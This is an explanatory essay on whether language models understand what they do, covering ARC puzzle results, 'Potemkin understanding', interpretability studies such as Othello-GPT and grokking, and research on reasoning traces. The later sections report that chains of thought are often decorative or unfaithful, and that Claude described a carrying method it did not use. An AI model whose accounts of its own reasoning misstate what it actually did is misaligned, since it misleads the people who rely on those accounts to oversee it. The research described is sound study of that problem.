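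Entrants may design their systems specifically for these tests, so their results are weaker evidence of how a model copes with tasks it wasn't prepared for than the commercial models' scores are. But the results do show that a model well behind the leaders can learn most of these games if the software helps it test its guesses and remember what it learns. Frieder attributes the success to a combination of many design choices.

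### The right grid from the wrong rule

A correct answer doesn't show that the solver found the intended rule. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute examined this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models from 2025 to state the rule in words as well as give the grid, then compared the models' rules with those of people who had solved the same puzzles in an earlier study.

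In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A person wrote exactly that, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote nearly the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that represents each colour, and remove the first two. The colour numbers are arbitrary, so this rule fit the examples only by chance, and it gave the wrong grid for the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to list the colour numbers that appear least often and take the second smallest. This rule was also accidental, but it gave the right answer.

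The team sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule used the idea behind the puzzle, an unintended rule fitted the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule didn't fit them. One researcher classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed the doubtful cases. When four of them independently classified the same 192 rules, each pair agreed on about 85 percent of them on average. In more than 90 percent of the cases the team examined, the rule a model stated matched the grid it gave, so the stated rules were probably a fair guide to how the models had solved the puzzles.

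The table shows the results when the models received the puzzles as digits and could use Python. The last two columns are shares of the correct grids only.

| | Correct grids | With an unintended rule | With an incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 10% | 9% |
| People | 73% | 3% | 4% |

So o3 got slightly more grids right than people did, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came without the intended rule. The human figures are uncertain because the team couldn't classify 19 percent of the rules behind people's correct grids. If none of those rules was the intended one, people would have done about as badly as o3. That is very unlikely, but the true gap may be smaller than the one in the table.

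The models did far worse with pictures. At medium effort and without Python, each got less than 6 percent of the grids right. With Python, o3 got 29 percent right, Claude 7 percent and Gemini 6 percent. But they stated the intended rule more often, on 40, 14 and 24 percent of the puzzles respectively. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Judging the models by their scores alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the rules when they worked from digits and underestimate it when they worked from pictures.

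The comparison isn't quite fair, since people saw coloured pictures and the models' odd rules often relied on digits. Someone who saw only rows of numbers might also start sorting them. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that other researchers had treated high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that their own results undermine this inference whatever people would do with digits.

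An unintended rule is sometimes just a different way of solving the puzzle, and dismissing it because no person would think of it would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. But some of these rules would fail on slightly different puzzles. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude found a shortcut, much as BERT did with the word "not". Claude picked out the bottom shape by how sparsely it filled its surroundings, which worked for every grid in the puzzle but would fail if the bottom shape were dense.

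### More grids and more uses for the same rule

More test grids for the same puzzle should expose a model that has found only a shortcut. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 percent.

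If a model either applied the rule perfectly or didn't have it at all, it would solve all ten grids or hardly any. Qwen often solved some and missed others, so it must have had partial rules or made slips. Slips add up, as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. A solver that has the rule and gets each grid right 95 percent of the time will get all ten right only about 60 percent of the time.

The study also illustrates Chollet's distinction between skill and learning. Mondorf and colleagues trained a tiny network, with 18 million weights, on nothing but these puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got all ten test grids right in only 2 percent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so in 58 percent, far more than Qwen. It became better at these puzzles than any of the language models, but it needed eight times as many examples.

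*PotARCin* tests whether models can use a rule for tasks other than completing a grid. In the puzzle with the grey cells, someone who understands the rule could work backwards from a green, a red and a yellow row to find where the grey cells were. Beger, Yi and Mitchell asked models to do this and four other things: write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs follow it, make up a new pair, and repair a faulty one.

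The team used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which the models had probably seen. Five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed between 63 and 89 percent of the grids in the ordinary way, but managed all five other uses on only 21 to 58 percent. On 50 new puzzles that the team made by hand, the figure was between 1 and 8 percent.

Part of the drop comes from requiring five successes at once, as with the ten test grids. The team also checked the new puzzles only lightly. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could complete the grid, and didn't measure how many people could manage all five uses. The scores on single uses are easier to interpret. On the new puzzles, the models wrote a correct program for only 6 to 25 percent of the rules, which is low for models that write software so well.

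Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program for a public puzzle but made a mistake in another use of the rule, the mistake conflicted with the program about four times in five. This is limited evidence that the models contradicted themselves, because a wrong answer will nearly always conflict with a correct program. The models also answered each question in a new conversation, where they couldn't see the program, so they may have found the rule in one conversation and missed it in the next. GPT-5.4 got all five uses right on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups. This inconsistency suggests that its grasp of many rules was unreliable, whether or not it contradicted itself.

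### What a perfect score shows

Astra can't have won ARC-AGI-3 by looking up answers, as Block's lookup table would, because the games were private and new. Winning with a rule that fits only by accident is also harder in a game than in a grid puzzle, because a mistaken idea from the first level wastes actions on later ones. Astra's results are therefore much better evidence that a system has grasped the rules than a correct grid is.

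A sceptic can reply that the new games were of a familiar kind. ARC Prize worried from the start that companies might train models on many similar games of their own, and it aims to report only systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. But outsiders can't see what is in the training data. The best score rose from under 1 percent to 99.9 percent in about six months, which could reflect a general improvement, practice on similar games, better harnesses, or all of these.

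Practice would matter a great deal for Chollet's question. The score counts only the actions a model takes within a game, not its earlier experience. If Astra had practised on a million similar games, its efficiency on the last 55 would be less impressive, just as one wouldn't call someone a quick learner for picking up a language related to nine they already spoke. Practice matters less for whether Astra understood the games it played. Someone who has played video games for years may learn a new one faster than a beginner, but that experience doesn't make them understand it any less.

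The other main reply is that the test is narrow. The games are small and closed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and there is always a way to win. ARC Prize points out these limits and doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. It is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas rather than applying known ones.

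ARC Prize said when it launched the games that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so this is not necessarily a case of changing the standard after the fact. By Chollet's criterion, general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. No single test can show that this has happened. Likewise, failing ARC-AGI-4 would reveal a limit on what Astra can do, but it wouldn't show that Astra failed to understand the games it has already won.

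## When a model's explanations and its performance come apart

In the grid puzzles, a model sometimes stated a rule correctly and then gave an answer that broke it. A good explanation usually shows that a pupil can also do the work, but it is less reliable evidence with a language model, which can explain an idea well and still misapply it. A model can also write pages of reasoning that have little to do with how it reached its answer.

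### Why a short exam works for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why a few questions are enough to show that a person understands something. Someone who understands haiku could judge whether any poem is one, but an examiner doesn't need to try every poem, because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. A student who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake every time, so one good question exposes it.

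The paper makes this precise. Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that labels each of them valid or invalid, f* is the correct interpretation, and H is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f is in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

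So no person can answer all of S correctly and still misunderstand the concept. But this guarantee covers only the interpretations in H. A system that misunderstands things in ways no person does could answer every question in S correctly and still make mistakes elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that the minister Grigory Potemkin, according to legend, used to impress Catherine the Great. A model that scores 95 percent on an exam should still score about 95 percent on more questions of the same kind, but the score no longer shows that the model can use the ideas outside the exam.

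The paper's main example is about rhyme. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose other lines end in "out", "frost" and "lost". The word should rhyme with "out", but GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no.

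A careless student might give this combination of answers, so Mancoridis and colleagues probably overstate the case when they write that no human would. Still, the mistake is odd for anyone who can state the rule. "Soft" suits a cat and shares a vowel with "frost" and "lost", so perhaps the neighbouring words influenced GPT-4o more than the rule did.

### Defining a concept and using it

The team tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, the model had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, make up an example under extra conditions, and edit an example so that it fitted or stopped fitting.

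The table shows how often models made mistakes after defining the concept correctly. For judging examples, the table gives the undoubled error rate, while the paper doubles it so that 1 means guessing, and reports an overall figure of 0.55.

| | Judging examples | Making up an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
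| Qwen2-VL (Alibaba) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27% | 40% | 40% |

These rates are high for concepts that the models could define almost perfectly. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) reports a similar gap in arithmetic. Two models explained perfectly how to compare decimals but did not compare them reliably. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, even worked through 9.90 and 9.11 correctly as a teaching example.

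### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like the student with the eight-syllable line. To check, Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30 percent, where guessing would give 50. The average over nine models was 11 percent. (The paper doubles these rates too.)

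The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini gave contradictory answers in only about 2 percent of cases. But DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at using the concepts, so incoherence can't explain most of its mistakes.

A second test gave different results. When a model answered an ordinary exam question correctly, the team had it write five related questions, answer them, and then grade its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they were third cousins. When grading, however, it marked that answer wrong. The models' grades conflicted with their answers about 31 percent of the time on average, and 33 percent of the time for o3-mini.

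Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But the test counts slips as well as misunderstandings. The team also asked the models for slightly wrong answers, to catch any that approve everything. If a model accidentally gave a right answer and correctly graded it as right, that would still count against it.

### Is there anything behind the facade?

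The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people. The post also criticises the study for having no human comparison group, but accepts the results as some evidence that the models generalise badly, on the grounds that people probably wouldn't fail as often.

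Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They simulated a stricter exam, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass, and found that passing it predicted later success only modestly better than passing the original one. But they counted a model as successful later only if it got ten further questions right, and occasional slips add up over ten questions just as they do over ten test grids. They also list mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make, but the list doesn't show how many of the failures are this strange.

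Some of the tasks were also harder than they sound. For one game-theory concept, a model had to create a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of "Pareto optimal" outcomes (those where no player can gain unless another loses). Someone could understand Pareto optimality and still get that wrong. For the psychological biases, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I Overreacting", and the correct answer was the one chosen by most of a group of three psychologists. A model could disagree with two of the three about whether a worried boyfriend showed "naive cynicism" and still understand the term.

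These objections concern how often models fail. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept the failures but question what follows from them. They argue that people who can explain an idea can usually also apply it and spot mistakes in it, so we treat each ability as a sign of the others. In a language model, separate mechanisms may support these abilities. They compare the model to a jury with a new panel each day, which works only from notes left on the table and must return one verdict. An expert juror may be absent, silent, badly briefed or outvoted, and the verdict alone doesn't show which of these happened.

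On this view, GPT-4o had some knowledge behind the facade, since it could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that its own line broke it. But it lacked control, in that the knowledge shown in its explanation did not determine the word it wrote. That seems a fairer description than "illusion". It is still a serious shortcoming in the dependence sense of understanding, which requires being able to work out what follows from the rule. Researchers would have to examine the inside of the network to find out whether the right mechanism was present but overridden, because the poems alone cannot show this.

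### Irrelevant reasoning that still helps

A reasoning model writes a long explanation before it answers. The explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computed to reach the answer, and readers naturally assume it does. Whether the explanation affects the answer is a separate question, because it may improve the answer without describing the computation.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studied a case in which a program could check every step. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained networks with half a billion weights from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how the search algorithm A* had solved it, and the route. A* scores each cell it might explore by

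f = g + h

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell that is six steps from the start, with the goal four columns and three rows away, scores 6 + 7 = 13. A* always explores the cell with the lowest score next, and the record lists what it did with each cell.

Networks that learned to write such records before the route found more correct routes than networks trained on routes alone. But they often wrote an invalid record and then gave a correct route. The checker was strict, and a record it rejected for one wrong number might still have been useful. A further experiment is harder to explain this way, because the team gave every training maze an unrelated record, taken from a different maze. Networks trained on these mismatched records did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on kinds of maze they hadn't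 seen in training.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, add that accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. They suggest that the pattern a network fits must be consistent but need not be meaningful. They also took a network trained on complicated mazes and tested it on grids with no walls between start and goal. It failed, often writing extremely long records, in many cases until it ran out of room, although anyone who understood the purpose of the search would have seen that none was needed.

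The swapped records show that a network can learn to do without meaningful text, but not that a network trained on meaningful text ignores it, because the swap took place in training and produced a different network. The position paper also describes experiments with ordinary language, in which the group trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions using either correct or incorrect intermediate steps, always paired with correct final answers. The models trained on incorrect steps did better. In other work the paper cites, small models improved at mathematics and programming even when the worked solutions they learned from contained mostly wrong operations.

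In 2024, researchers at New York University found that under the right conditions, strings of dots could work in place of a model's readable chain of thought, Quanta Magazine reports. William Merrill, one of the researchers, concluded that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

Dots can help because every extra token allows more computation. But a dot doesn't carry an intermediate result forward, as a written "14" does. Dots should therefore help most with work that can be done in parallel, and least with long sequences of steps that each depend on the one before.

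### How many steps affect the answer?

The maze networks were small and specially built. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in openly available reasoning models, and a later version of the paper covers models from 2026. They cut a chain of thought off after a given step, made the model answer at once, and noted how likely it was to give the same answer as after the full chain. Then they repeated this with small changes to the numbers in that step, in all the earlier steps, or in both. If P is the probability of the original answer, the score of a step is

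necessity = P(earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose, using invented figures, that altering a step lowers the probability from 90 to 86 percent when the earlier steps are intact, and from 30 to 10 percent when they aren't. The step's score is the average of 0.04 and 0.20, or 0.12. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it shifts the probability by an average of at most half a percentage point.

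On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35 percent for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some decorative steps, a model appeared to check its own work. When the team altered the numbers before such a check, a model sometimes ignored the correct check and gave the wrong answer.

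The measure probably misses some useful steps. Because the model has to answer immediately, a step gets credit only for what it contributes at that moment. An early step that picks the right method may not improve the answer until the model has carried the method out, so altering that step would hardly change the score. Zhao, Sun and colleagues found that later steps score higher on average, which is consistent with this.

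A pruning experiment partly addresses this worry. The team removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the shortened chain back to the model, which still got most of the answers right. So the model didn't need the removed steps once it had the others, though it might have needed them to write the others in the first place. But when the team trained a smaller Nvidia model on shortened chains, that model learned to solve MATH problems with 488 tokens on average instead of 732. Its accuracy stayed at 88 percent, so much of the missing text must have been padding.

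### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati has proposed an explanation for these results. He thinks a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, which he places somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. The intermediate text does not record a line of thought. It fills the model's input with material that makes a good answer more likely to come next, rather as people mumble to themselves to jog their memory. Kambhampati and colleagues express the idea as an inequality. For a given task there may be some added text such that

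P(correct answer | task + added text) > P(correct answer | task)

and training teaches the model to produce such text. Nothing in the inequality requires the text to make sense to a reader.

If the hypothesis is right, readable text should not be essential, which fits the results with dots and swapped records. Forcing a model to write readably might even hurt its performance. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one reasoning model, R1-Zero, by rewarding only correct answers, and its chains of thought mixed English and Chinese. According to the position paper, accuracy fell when the company retrained the model to write consistent English. Models should also improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and so select millions of examples to learn from. And they should fail when a problem needs more steps than they have learned to imitate, which is how Kambhampati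 interprets Apple's results with the Tower of Hanoi.

Most of these predictions also follow from the more ordinary view that models do reason, but reason best on the kinds of problems they were trained on most. Telling the two views apart requires a problem unlike any in the training data and a definition of "approximate" precise enough that solving the problem would count against retrieval. In ARC-AGI-3, the best models worked through new games by testing guesses about the rules and saving what they learned. If that counts as retrieval, then retrieval includes much of what people mean by understanding.

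Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds the opposite view, that the company's model reasons as a human would. As evidence, he pointed Quanta Magazine to the published chain of thought behind one of its mathematical proofs. But the magazine notes that OpenAI had published a summary, rewritten by two experts with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of thought private, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the leading models. There is also reason to expect the raw chains to be unfaithful, because this kind of training usually rewards only the final answer. A bad argument that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a good one. Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, told the magazine that he doubts such training encourages faithful chains.

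### The mirage study

Zhao, Tan and colleagues, another team at Arizona State University, reached a similar conclusion with a different method, in the experiment in which small models trained to shift and rotate strings of letters almost never got a new pairing of the two operations fully right. Sometimes a model wrote a correct step but gave a wrong answer, and sometimes it gave the right answer after writing an incorrect step.

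| Pairings in training | Pairing in the test | Correct written step | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three | Rotate twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| The other three | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| One shift and one rotation | The same two in the opposite order | 0% | 100% |

When an operation was repeated, the models wrote the first step correctly and then seem to have continued as in a similar pairing from training. The bottom row looks stranger, but it occurs because the two operations give the same result in either order. Shifting APPLE gives NCCYR, and rotating that gives CCYRN. Rotating first gives PPLEA, and shifting that also gives CCYRN. A model that applied the operations in the order it had learned would write the wrong intermediate string but still reach the right answer.

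Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Models trained on problems with a fixed number of operations failed when that number changed. Inserting a single meaningless token into the question lowered accuracy too, especially when the token fell among the letters or the names of the operations.

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Sean Goedecke argues that the toy task isn't reasoning at all, much the same complaint he made about Apple's puzzles. In his view, reasoning means choosing between approaches, and real reasoning models constantly write things like "wait, what if we tried" something else. A model limited to letters and two operations has no way to switch approaches. He also thinks that a model with about 600,000 weights is too small for us to learn much from, and that people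 also do badly outside their own field.

The complaint about size is weaker now that the paper includes models of up to three billion weights trained from scratch and reports similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after further training on the same letter tasks. The complaint about language still stands, and Zhao, Tan and colleagues concede that their letter world may not capture the richness of natural language. A person who had learned to rotate a string once could surely rotate it twice, but people know from long experience that operations can be repeated, whereas the small models were trained only on three pairings. Their failure shows that imitating worked steps need not produce a general method, but not that models trained on most of the internet have only imitated.

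### When the written steps do the work

Several of these studies also contain evidence that the text matters. The maze networks did better with records than without them. When Zhao, Sun and colleagues removed the highest-scoring steps instead of the lowest, accuracy fell quickly. They also found that larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when its harness preserved its reasoning, though OpenAI also made other changes.

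Problem difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. If a model can find the answer in a single pass, the reasoning it writes beforehand will seem to have no effect on the answer. But when a problem has too many dependent steps for one pass, the model has to write down intermediate results. Most evidence that written reasoning doesn't affect the answer comes from problems that are fairly easy for the models tested. The natural test would be to measure the effect of written reasoning on problems that a model can solve only with a chain of thought.

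If the answer stays the same after a reasoning step is altered, the result is also ambiguous. The model may not have used the step, or it may have detected the error. In one example from *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a model given altered numbers followed a later check in its own text and recovered the right answer, as a person would after finding a copying error halfway down the page. This kind of robustness is a sign of understanding, but counting unchanged answers can't distinguish it from cases where the model didn't use the step.

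*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model that imitates the way people think through a problem can arrive at new information, and that this makes the imitation a kind of reasoning. The argument is persuasive when the model uses the steps to reach its answer, since someone who imitates long division accurately has divided. It doesn't apply to steps that look like a calculation but play no part in producing the answer.

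### People explain themselves badly too

An unfaithful explanation is weaker evidence that a model lacks understanding if people's explanations are also unreliable. In a 1977 paper that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have little access to the causes of their own choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the right. When asked why, they mentioned its quality, and hardly anyone accepted that its position could have affected their choice.

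The comparison is limited because the shoppers explained themselves after choosing, while a chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it. For this reason, Kambhampati and colleagues set aside explanations given after the fact. But a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing, in which case the rest of its text is more like the shoppers' reasons than like a calculation.

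The stockings experiment showed that the shoppers didn't know why they had chosen as they did, but it didn't show that people can't tell good cloth from bad. Similarly, a chain of thought that misdescribes a model's computation is evidence that the model lacks one kind of understanding, which is knowing what it is doing and why. It is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't grasp the problem, because the model may have used a sound method and described it wrongly. When Claude added 36 and 59, for example, it got the right answer but then described the method taught in schools, which its network had not used.

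## What is found inside the network

Anthropic's researchers traced what Claude's network did during the sum, so they know it did not carry the one. Block argued that good answers are only evidence about the process behind them. With a language model, people can examine that process directly. Anyone with the model's weights can read every number the network computes, or change some of them mid-calculation and let the network continue, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

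### Probes and interventions

As a network processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read a particular fact from the activations, such as whether the text is about a bridge. Researchers train it on labelled examples and test it on new ones. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

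score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A positive score means yes and a negative score means no.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a mechanic can tell an engine's speed from its sound, but the sound doesn't drive the car. A flexible probe may also compute the fact itself from other information in the activations, so researchers run the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

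An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the activations so that they stand for something else, let the network finish, and see whether the output changes to match. Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this pattern at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The pattern can clearly control what the model writes, but this test doesn't show how much it affects the output at normal strength.

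### A board learned from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

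For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5, with no rules and no information about which squares are adjacent. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. The team then trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy made illegal moves 0.02 percent of the time, so memorised games can't explain its success.

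Othello-GPT might still have relied on shortcuts instead of keeping track of the board. To check, the team trained probes to predict each square's state (empty, black or white) from its activations. Linear probes misread at least 20 percent of the squares, which was not much better than their result on an untrained network. More flexible probes, themselves small neural networks, misread as few as 1.7 percent in Othello-GPT but about 26 percent in the untrained network.

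Next, the team changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, and checked whether the network predicted the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board, and its new predictions averaged 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have been in Othello-GPT's training data, so it must have worked out the legal moves from the board it represented. It had a world model, an internal representation that tracks a changing situation and that the system uses.

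The linear probes had failed because they were trained to distinguish black discs from white ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead, and these read the board almost perfectly. This makes sense because the network predicts both players' moves, and the next move depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and found similar representations of the board in all of them.

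Beckmann and Queloz report that even Othello-GPT contains many narrow rules alongside its representation of the board. One rule updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Others track how far the game has gone and favour edge squares near the end. In the last few moves, the network seems to rely less on its representation of the board, perhaps because simple rules are then good enough.

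### Addition on a circle

Finding a general rule is a different achievement from keeping track of a board. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0. So 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and 126 − 113 = 13.

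The network was trained on only some of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call such a late jump "grokking". In this experiment it happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which discourages storing many separate answers.

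The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It turns a into an angle α, which is a/113 of a full circle, and b into an angle β in the same way. Adding the numbers then means adding the angles, for which there are standard formulas:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

These need only multiplication, addition and subtraction. The count starts again after a full circle of 113 steps, so the network never has to subtract 113. For example, a turn of 55 steps followed by one of 71 ends at step 13.

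The network then scores every possible answer c by how close it is to that point:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The right answer, 13 in this case, always scores 1. The number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to distinguish them reliably from the right answer. A larger k separates neighbours better but gives high scores to some wrong answers further away. With k = 2, for example, 69 and 70 also score 0.998, although with k = 1 they score almost −1. The network adds up the scores for five values of k, and only the right answer scores high for all five.

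The researchers confirmed this by switching off parts of the network at different points in training. They disabled the rotation circuit (a circuit is a part of a network that carries out a particular computation) to measure how well the network did from memory alone, then disabled everything else to measure how well the circuit did alone. The circuit had formed before the jump in test scores, which came as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. For a while, then, the network contained a general method of addition but still failed the test, so its performance didn't reflect its competence.

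### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model learns arithmetic alongside everything else, so its method could be quite different from that of a network trained only on arithmetic. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported tracing the circuits of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's website for this kind of research. They broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, and mapped which features influenced which as the model produced an answer.

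*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two parallel paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the answer. It has features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit. It has a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which leads to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together the two paths give 95. Like many people, Claude has memorised the sums of single digits, but it doesn't carry the one.

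The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes had begun at minute 6 and Claude had to predict the end time, minute 45. It was also active where Claude had to give the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Counting from 1959, the year before the journal began, volume 36 belongs to 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So Claude was using the feature to calculate the year, and the same component carries out a step that many different tasks share.

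It is less clear whether this amounts to a method of addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each cover some cases. For example, they classified one neuron as responding to results between 4 and 6, and it most strongly promotes the answer 5. No single rule can do a sum, but enough of them together can identify the right answer. Beckmann and Queloz add that ordinary language models also use rotations for addition, so partial rules and something like the small network's method can work together.

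Partial rules might help explain GPT-4's trouble with base nine. A stored rule that 7 plus 2 ends in 9 is wrong in base nine, where the sum ends in 0, and the model would need a different rule for every pair of digits that adds up to nine or more. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 failed for this reason, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is a different model. But rules tuned to base ten would produce the pattern Wu and colleagues found, in which accuracy depended on how common a base was.

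Circuit tracing also found steps that Claude had worked out but not written down. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache, and asked what other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never mentioned it. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite. This is a common symptom of gallbladder disease, which Claude had also represented as a possible diagnosis. The change is good evidence that the diagnosis helped determine the question. The researchers stress that their maps of Claude's computation are incomplete, and in some other experiments they had to push features far beyond their usual strength to get an effect.

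### What Claude can report about itself

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced its network on this longer prompt too and found the same two paths as before. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while its ability to add came from the adjustment of its weights, and nothing in training ensured that its explanations would match how it adds.

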